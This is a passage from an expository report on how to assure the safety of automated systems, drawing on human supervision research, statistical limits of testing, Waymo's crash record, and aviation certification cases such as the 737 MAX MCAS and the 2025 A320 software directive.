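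Time is therefore one of the most useful things a designer can give an operator. The Air France crew may have had more time than they realised, because according to the BEA the aircraft would have stayed nearly level if nobody had moved the stick forwards or backwards. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that a machine can stop cheaply and safely. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and she thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Designers often assume instead that a human will respond quickly, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

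Some organisations cannot give a supervisor enough time to check a system's output. Thomas Dietterich, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), discusses face recognition by the police in South Wales, where 2,451 of 2,685 alarms at public events were false. Officers at an event can check each alarm before acting on it, but an officer with a body camera confronting an apparently armed person has no time to do so, and Dietterich argues that nobody should deploy the technology in that situation.

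Operators also need regular practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time on a simulator. Going by the BEA's findings, the exercises should include surprises, because pilots who know which failure is coming do not learn to deal with being startled. Practice at noticing errors is harder to arrange. Making the real system fail more often would keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would stop trusting it. Airports instead insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

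### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

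The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash fits her description fairly well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Even if the operator deserved this, it seems odd that the people who removed the second operator and switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking faced no charges.

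The Air France case shows that courts can resist the tendency Elish describes. In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). It fined each of them €225,000, the legal maximum. Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported, so the ruling may not be final.

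Blaming the operator can also leave the danger in place, because a company that considers the operator the whole problem may hire another one for the same impossible job. Kroll and colleagues see a similar habit in AI safety, where many common methods leave front-line developers and users responsible for noticing danger. Warning users to check a model's answers takes its developer almost no effort, but it reduces the risk only if users have the time and knowledge to check, and a source of information other than the model.

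## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

If supervisors miss some of a system's rare errors, its developer needs evidence that the system itself makes few enough dangerous ones. The developer can measure the rate of frequent accidents by running the system for a long time and counting them. But the worst accidents may be so rare that measuring their rate would take longer than the system will be in use.

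### The zero-accident bound

If a system has accidents at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. A system that averages one accident per 1,000 hours therefore has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without one, so 1,000 accident-free hours are weak evidence that a system's accident rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

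To claim with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below r per hour, a tester needs a test long enough that a system with rate r would have only a 5% chance of passing it without an accident. That chance is e^(−rT) for a test of T hours, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives rT = ln 20, or about 3. The system must therefore run for about 3/r hours without an accident.

Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. Testing 1,000 units at once would still take 342 years. Driverless cars would need less testing, but still a lot. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles of driving, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

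A death during the test does not prove that the fleet is worse than human drivers, but the tester then needs more miles:

| Accidents during the test | Exposure needed | Miles needed to show fewer than 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/r | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/r | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/r | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8/r | 646 million |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, they arrived at 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove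 their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them.

A stricter target requires proportionally more driving. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) quotes a former head of Volkswagen who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths would not be nearly enough for the public to accept driverless cars. To show a hundredfold reduction, a fleet would need to drive 25 billion miles without a death.

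### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Software engineers have looked for ways to show that a system is safe enough with less testing. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected them.

One shortcut is a reliability growth model. Testers fix each fault they find, record how the intervals between failures lengthen, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli found that such models still require far too much testing. If the longest interval so far is 10,000 hours, for example, the testers would have to extend the trend 100,000-fold to reach a billion hours, and the next fix might introduce a new fault.

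Another shortcut is to have separate teams write two versions of the same program, in the hope that they will not fail together as Ariane 5's identical units did. But different programmers may make the same mistake in the same difficult part. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates. A tester would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which is as hard as measuring an equally low failure rate for a single program.

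In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini also considered arguments from good engineering practice and from the system's structure. They accepted that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one of them, but argued that even this claim would not be strong enough for the most demanding targets.

These arguments apply to extremely low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. For instance, a claim that a shutdown system fails less than once in 1,000 demands needs only about 3,000 successful tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say even this is harder than it sounds, because the tests must be a random sample of the situations the system will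 meet in use, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the testers must judge every result correctly.

Testers usually judge results against the requirements, which may be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its requirements. They trace every accident in which a modern aircraft failed to requirements that did not deal with some hazard, so more tests against the same requirements would not have helped.

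### Updates and new cities

The formula 3/r holds only if the accident rate stays constant, so both the system and its surroundings must stay the same. Strictly, testing must start again from zero after a software update, because the update may introduce a new fault.

That is too strict for most purposes, since most of the software usually stays the same and many updates remove faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But this doesn't show that any particular update is safe.

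Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions when it compares its cars with human drivers. It says that smaller groups of miles would give less certain results and that vehicle safety researchers often combine versions this way. But a combined figure can hide a recent change. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, or 0.6 per 50 million. They drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If an update at the start of April had tripled the rate of such crashes, the expected number in those three months would have been 1.7, with a 19% chance of none.

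A new city raises a similar problem, because miles driven in one city are not equivalent to miles driven in another. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. None of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

In its notes for September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out of its comparison with human drivers because its cars had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which Waymo's website lists as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Atlanta's record on crashes that cause any injury is much stronger evidence because those crashes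 are more common.

### Rare situations

A situation can be so rare that no fleet meets it during testing, and there can be so many such situations that together they cause most of the deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets some rare situation once every 10 million miles and that one in ten of these encounters kills somebody. Rare situations then cause one death per 100 million miles. The developer drives 250 million miles and perfectly fixes every kind of situation that the cars meet. How much this helps depends on how many kinds there are:

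| Kinds of rare situation | Each kind occurs once per | Share of kinds met in the test | Deaths per 100 million miles after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 million miles | 92% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 billion miles | 22% | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10 billion miles | 2.5% | 0.98 |

The death rate before the fixes is the same in every row, so the developer could not tell from the number of deaths which row the car is in. A better clue is whether new kinds of serious incidents keep occurring. If almost every serious incident is unlike the previous ones, most of the remaining risk probably comes from situations the developer has not yet seen.

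Some hazards also depend more on time than on distance. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet drives 250 million miles in about fifteen months, and San Francisco may well have no major earthquake in that time. An earthquake would also affect hundreds of cars at once, whereas the formula assumes that accidents are independent.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

Testers need fewer hours of testing if they already have good reason to trust the system. Bayesian methods account for this by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, then adjusting these probabilities as results come in.

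According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that has run for n hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another n if nothing else is known about it. But if engineers have studied the design thoroughly and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault, then after n hours without a failure they can expect another 10n.

The size of this gain depends heavily on the starting confidence. Suppose a system either has no dangerous faults or has faults that cause failures at some unknown rate. After n hours without a failure, its chance of running another 10n hours without one is at least 96% if the engineers began 95% confident that it had no such faults. If they began 50% confident, the minimum is only about 60%. In both cases most of the assurance comes from the starting confidence, because a system without faults would pass a test of any length, so engineers who are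 overconfident at the start will still be overconfident after the test.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this method with gradual release. A system might need to avoid catastrophic failure for a billion hours over the life of the whole fleet, but for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few units are in service. With good prior evidence, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin the release. Each year of safe operation then provides evidence to justify a larger fleet the next year.

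Philip Koopman, the automated-vehicle specialist who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, objects to this approach when the developer relies only on tests and accumulated experience. He also points out that the first users face a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the first users face more risk, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is acceptable from the first day.

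Starting confidence is hard to justify for AI. In conventional software it comes from understanding how the design works, but Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a machine-learning system well enough to justify it. A developer could instead use the record of an earlier version, but would have to show that the two versions and their conditions of use are similar enough. The Ariane 5 engineers relied partly on such a record when they trusted a navigation unit that had worked on Ariane 4.

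### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo has published far more evidence than other robotaxi companies. Its comparison covers Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below follow from the percentages on Waymo's website for the period up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
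| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Such differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's count is smallest for serious crashes, at three, and even the upper 95% limit on that count, 7.8, would be an 87% reduction from 58.

The larger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. People do not report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, Waymo's count of serious crashes would double, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

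Critics also object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

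The objection about drivers is harder to answer, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's cars are safer than the average for all human driving in these places, but that average includes drunk driving, and a careful driver may also be much safer than average.

Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes belonged in the second group, and found only 64 in driverless operation. The rate for this group was 35% lower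 than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

IIHS could calculate these rates only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. The IIHS president said the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Waymo's record on deaths

Waymo's mileage already exceeds the 250 million miles in the zero-accident calculation, but its record includes at least two deaths. On 19 January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, according to a local news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Waymo may not have been at fault in either crash, but the comparison counts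 crashes regardless of fault for both Waymo and human drivers.

Waymo's fleet has had two deaths in 271.3 million miles. If it has no more, it will need a total of about 525 million miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 3.3 deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 37% chance of two deaths or fewer over that distance, which is far too high to conclude that Waymo's fleet is safer. At its recent pace, Waymo would reach 525 million miles about fifteen months after June 2026.

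The national rate is only a rough comparison because it includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Waymo considers its mileage too small to support a separate result on deaths.

Comparing rates of less severe crashes takes less driving. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show a lower rate by driving less than a million miles without an injury crash. To infer anything about deaths from this, a researcher must assume that the same share of injury crashes is fatal for the fleet as for human drivers.

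Waymo's figures give reason to doubt this assumption. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. If the same ratio held for Waymo, its 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, instead of three. The mix of crashes may be part of the reason. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle hitting another from behind, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, and Waymo has almost eliminated injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The human ratio overestimates Waymo's serious crashes, and it could underestimate those of a system that rarely crashes but occasionally drives at full speed into a closed lane.

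Simulation can test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about mistakes that people make, such as speeding or driving drunk. The evidence depends on simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones, and on future fatal crashes resembling past ones. Human crashes also omit mistakes that people rarely make but a robotaxi might.

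The injury record and the simulations both make it likely that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Neither measures the size of the difference, and a few deaths in the next hundred million miles could change the estimate considerably.

### Hazards that a crash rate does not count

Waymo's crash figures count a stopped robotaxi only if there is a collision. Its comparison with human drivers would not count the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco blackout, even if the patient had died because of the delay. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car, such as when two other drivers swerve to avoid it and hit each other, even if people are hurt. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

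According to Infobae, Koopman argues that overall safety figures can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A company could address this by publishing other rates alongside its crash rate, such as minutes of blocked traffic, delays to emergency vehicles and entries into closed lanes. These events are more frequent than deaths, so a worsening trend would show up sooner.

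The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles for a meaningful result. So when California's regulator banned its cars from freeways in November 2026, the low crash rate on city streets was little help in deciding whether their freeway driving was safe.

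## How does aviation limit the risk that design leaves?

An airliner has to be acceptably safe before it carries its first passengers, so regulators judge a new design by analysing how it could fail, rather than waiting for a crash rate. This process is known as certification. Regulators then control how airlines fly and maintain the aircraft. The two most influential regulators are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose rules for large aircraft are similar.

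### From a function to a number

The manufacturer does most of the analysis, and the regulator reviews it. It has four steps:

1. List what the aircraft and its systems have to do, such as slowing down on the runway or showing the pilots their speed.
2. Work out what happens if the aircraft loses each function or performs it wrongly. A wrong function can be worse than a lost one. Pilots with a blank speed display know they have a problem, but a display that reads 40 knots too high may deceive them.
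3. Put each effect in a severity class.
4. Set a limit on how often it may occur per hour of flight, and show that the design stays below it.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to fly reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
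| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined. They assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which allows each failure once per billion hours.

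The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose airlines fly 2,000 aircraft of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 120 million hours. One kind of catastrophic failure exactly at the limit would have an 11% chance of occurring in that fleet. If 100 kinds were all at the limit, about twelve accidents would be expected. A summary of the European terms by the training company Sassofia (2024) describes a failure this rare as one that nobody expects during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. For the whole list of failures to meet that description, most of them have to be far below the limit.

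### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Testing cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a billion hours, but engineers can measure a rate of one in 100,000 hours and combine two parts. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

The rules therefore do not let a manufacturer rely on one extremely reliable part. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), a guidance document, a single failure should not prevent the aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. Engineers should also assume that more failures will follow on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. The document lists several design techniques and states that using only one is seldom adequate.

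Backups do not help much against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables them all. In 1989, an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The pilots steered with the two remaining engines and reached an airport, but more than 100 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing.

Hidden faults are another problem, as with the flat spare tyre. Suppose the main and backup computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, but the backup can break without anyone noticing until mechanics check it, which they do every 1,000 hours. At a random moment, the chance that the backup is already broken is about 0.5%, so the aircraft loses both computers about once in 20 million hours. That rate is 50 times the catastrophic limit, although each computer is as reliable as before. To meet the limit,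 mechanics would have to check the backup every 20 hours.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), a proposed rule that the agency made final in 2024, calls this pattern a "catastrophic single latent failure plus one". It also explains why some maintenance checks are part of the certified design. An airline that skipped them would be flying an aircraft with a failure rate the regulator had not approved.

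### Why software gets a level

Software fails when a situation triggers a mistake that was there from the beginning, as on Ariane 5, not because it wears out. Engineers have no credible way to estimate the hourly probability of such a failure before the software enters service.

Aviation regulators require more careful development where an error would do more harm. DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, has five levels based on how severe the effects of a failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or no effect on safety (E). Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 62 for level C and 26 for level D. They cover, for example, whether each requirement is clear, whether the code implements it, and whether someone other than the programmer has checked.

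Testing also becomes stricter. At level C, tests have to run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that every condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If the program lets the brakes deploy only when the aircraft is on the ground and the throttle is closed, the testers have to show that the brakes stay off when either condition is false.

This work finds many mistakes but does not produce a failure rate, and regulators accept the level as a substitute. The accident record partly supports them, since Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents to the requirements rather than the code. But the level depends on the severity class, so if engineers classify a dangerous failure as merely inconvenient, they will develop the function's software less rigorously and analyse its failures in less depth. The FAA's newer guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets the depth of analysis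 by severity class.

### Controls on how airlines use the aircraft

The analysis assumes that somebody flies the aircraft within its limits and repairs it on time. Regulators therefore require both. The flight manual gives the maximum speeds, weights and altitudes. A twin-engined aircraft may fly far from an airport only with special approval, which depends on its engines and the airline's maintenance. Pilots need a qualification for the type of aircraft and regular checks in a simulator, although Air France 447 showed that such training can leave out a situation the crew later faces.

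Aircraft often fly with something broken. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, approved by the regulator, of the parts that may be out of service, under what restrictions and for how long. For example, an airliner might be allowed to leave with one of its two air-conditioning units broken if it flies lower than usual and the airline repairs the unit within ten days. Like the interval between checks, the time limit restricts the risk of losing the second unit, which grows with every hour the aircraft flies on one.

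Airlines, pilots and mechanics also report incidents, which can reveal hazards that the analysis missed. If a regulator finds that an unsafe condition probably affects other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that anyone operating an affected aircraft must follow. The directive may require an inspection within a year or a repair before the next flight.

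### The A320 directive of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes American investigators' records. According to the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

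Airbus suspected an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of the computers that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. According to the BEA's preliminary account, the drop probably occurred as one ELAC took over from another. The aircraft had a recent version of the ELAC software, L104, which Airbus had developed to reduce the risk of pilots losing control, according to the trade site AeroMorning.

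On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. A particle from space can change a 0 in a computer's memory to a 1, or the reverse. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how aircraft usually survive this. Three computers can do the same calculation, so that two can outvote one that is wrong, and a program can store three copies of important values. Daniels, who helped to write DO-178C, used three copies in the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. He suspects that the affected software, L104, contained a new function that the other computers did not check and that had too little protection of its own, but he calls this a guess.

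EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives on the day of the announcement. EASA's took effect at 23:59 UTC the next day, according to the Czech CAA's *Vydání Emergency EASA AD 2025-0268-E na letadla A319, A320 a 321* (2025). Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The only flights allowed before then were up to three without passengers, to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

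About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* reported that about two-thirds of them needed only a return to the earlier software. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft might need the change, which would take three hours and cost $255 in labour for each aircraft. Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed correction on 1 December, so airlines had dealt with more than 98% of the affected fleet within three days of the alert.

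The regulators acted without knowing the exact cause. The American investigators described the software design only as a "possible contributing factor", and their investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* quotes researchers at the University of Surrey who found normal radiation levels for that altitude on the day. According to *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar monitoring centre SIDC, most specialists think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely than a particle from the Sun. Whatever the cause, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, warns that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Reinstalling the older software was an easy way to avoid that danger.

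The event also suggests that L104's certification missed something. In a fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day, a failure at the maximum rate allowed for catastrophic failures should occur about once in 57 years. The JetBlue drop was not catastrophic, so it does not prove that the software exceeded this limit. Still, Daniels is surprised that a problem engineers had understood for decades caused an upset so soon after the software's release.

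The correction could be made quickly only because an earlier version worked. The affected aircraft had carried passengers for another 29 days after the JetBlue flight while engineers looked for the cause.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

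Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. It assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it and, if necessary, switch off the stabiliser's motor, all within seconds. The rules allowed a system to depend on one sensor if its failure was classed as major. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees per activation, instead of 0.6, but didn't change the classification. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

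Some evidence went against the assumption about pilots. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. In a real failure, the false reading would also set off speed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shakes the control column.

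On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

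Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive, but it only told pilots which existing procedure to use. Such information is the weakest kind of measure in the order of protective measures. That December, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the design. Boeing was still working on new software when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the stabiliser's motor but were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators then grounded the type worldwide.

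An example with invented numbers shows how much the severity class mattered. Suppose the sensor gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, which just meets the limit for a major failure. If the aircraft will crash unless the pilots intervene, they have to save it in 9,999 of 10,000 cases to meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Even if they succeed 99% of the time, which would be impressive under those conditions, crashes are 100 times as frequent as the limit allows.

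The severity step therefore failed first, because Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would have ruled out relying on a single sensor, however reliable. Certification was a second check that should have caught the error, but Boeing employees did much of that work on the FAA's behalf, and important FAA staff did not know how powerful MCAS had become. The directive after the first crash again relied on pilots. Unlike Airbus in 2025, Boeing had no earlier version of the software that airlines could reinstall.

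The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. They must also practise for it in a simulator. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about changes to systems like MCAS and gives the agency more control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. The act also made the FAA review its assumptions about how pilots respond.

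These reforms address the right step, but that step still requires someone to judge how a surprised crew would behave. A manufacturer still saves money if that person concludes that the crew would cope.

### How much safer has flying become?

Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated how likely an airline passenger was to die in an accident or attack:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide |
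|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39 between the first period and the last. In 2024, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or one per 5.8 million flights. The figures vary a great deal from year to year. In 2025, the collision over Washington and the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 in Ahmedabad killed 305 people on the two airliners alone. With about five billion passengers that year, the risk of death was still roughly one in ten million.

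It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from certification, because there is no comparable group of uncertified airliners and other things improved too. Jet engines became more reliable, and airlines acquired better simulators, better weather forecasts, and devices that warn pilots of mountains and other aircraft. Regulators made several of these devices compulsory, so some of the improvement came from regulation but not from the analysis of failures.

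Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups and found that, between 2018 and 2022, passengers in the most dangerous group faced about 36 times the risk of those in the safest. Airlines in both groups buy most of their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, so differences in certified design cannot explain most of the gap. Training, maintenance, airports and supervision probably matter more. The comparison somewhat exaggerates their effect, because the groups partly reflect past safety records and poorer airlines may fly older aircraft.

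The 737 MAX is evidence that design matters. One wrong severity classification contributed to two crashes within five months, in a fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft, and MCAS has caused no crash since Boeing corrected it. Good design therefore seems necessary for today's low accident rate, but a large part of the improvement depends on what airlines and regulators do after certification.

### Machine learning in aircraft

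Machine learning does not fit easily into this system. DO-178C requires engineers to write down what the software must do and trace the code back to those requirements. The National Academies point out that a machine-learning component gets its specification from its training data, which can never cover every possible input. It is also unclear how to write a precise requirement for recognising an object in an image. Mathematical proofs do not yet work for large neural networks, so developers have to rely on testing, which cannot show that failures are rare enough to meet the limit for catastrophic ones.

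EASA sorts uses of AI by how much they leave to people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 works with a person, and level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal is part of EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

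Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from a dataset. It leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) for later. The consultation was to last three months, until February 2026. The proposal sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to build into the rules for particular parts of aviation through a second proposal in 2026. Until EASA completes that step, the framework does not give manufacturers a complete route to certification.

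In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA says it wants developers to show that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, that its data are representative, and that someone monitors its performance and controls changes to it. Developers must also link this evidence to the ordinary safety assessment, so if a model's errors could be catastrophic, the rest of the aircraft would still have to contain them.

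The FAA has moved more slowly towards special rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to use existing aviation requirements where possible and to start with uses where an error would do little harm. It also distinguishes models that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. Regulators can examine a particular version of a fixed model and, as with the A320, order airlines to remove it. If each aircraft's model kept learning from that aircraft's flights, a fleet of 6,000 could soon have 6,000 versions that the regulator had never examined.

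## How does nuclear power limit the risk that design leaves?

Nuclear engineers plan for accidents that their own precautions are supposed to prevent. They can't rely only on shutting a reactor down, because a day later a large one still gives off more than 10 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away 15 tonnes of water an hour. Plants therefore have several layers of protection, and their engineers calculate how often all the layers would fail together. If a layer is out of service, the operators have to restore it quickly or shut the reactor down.

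### Five levels of defence

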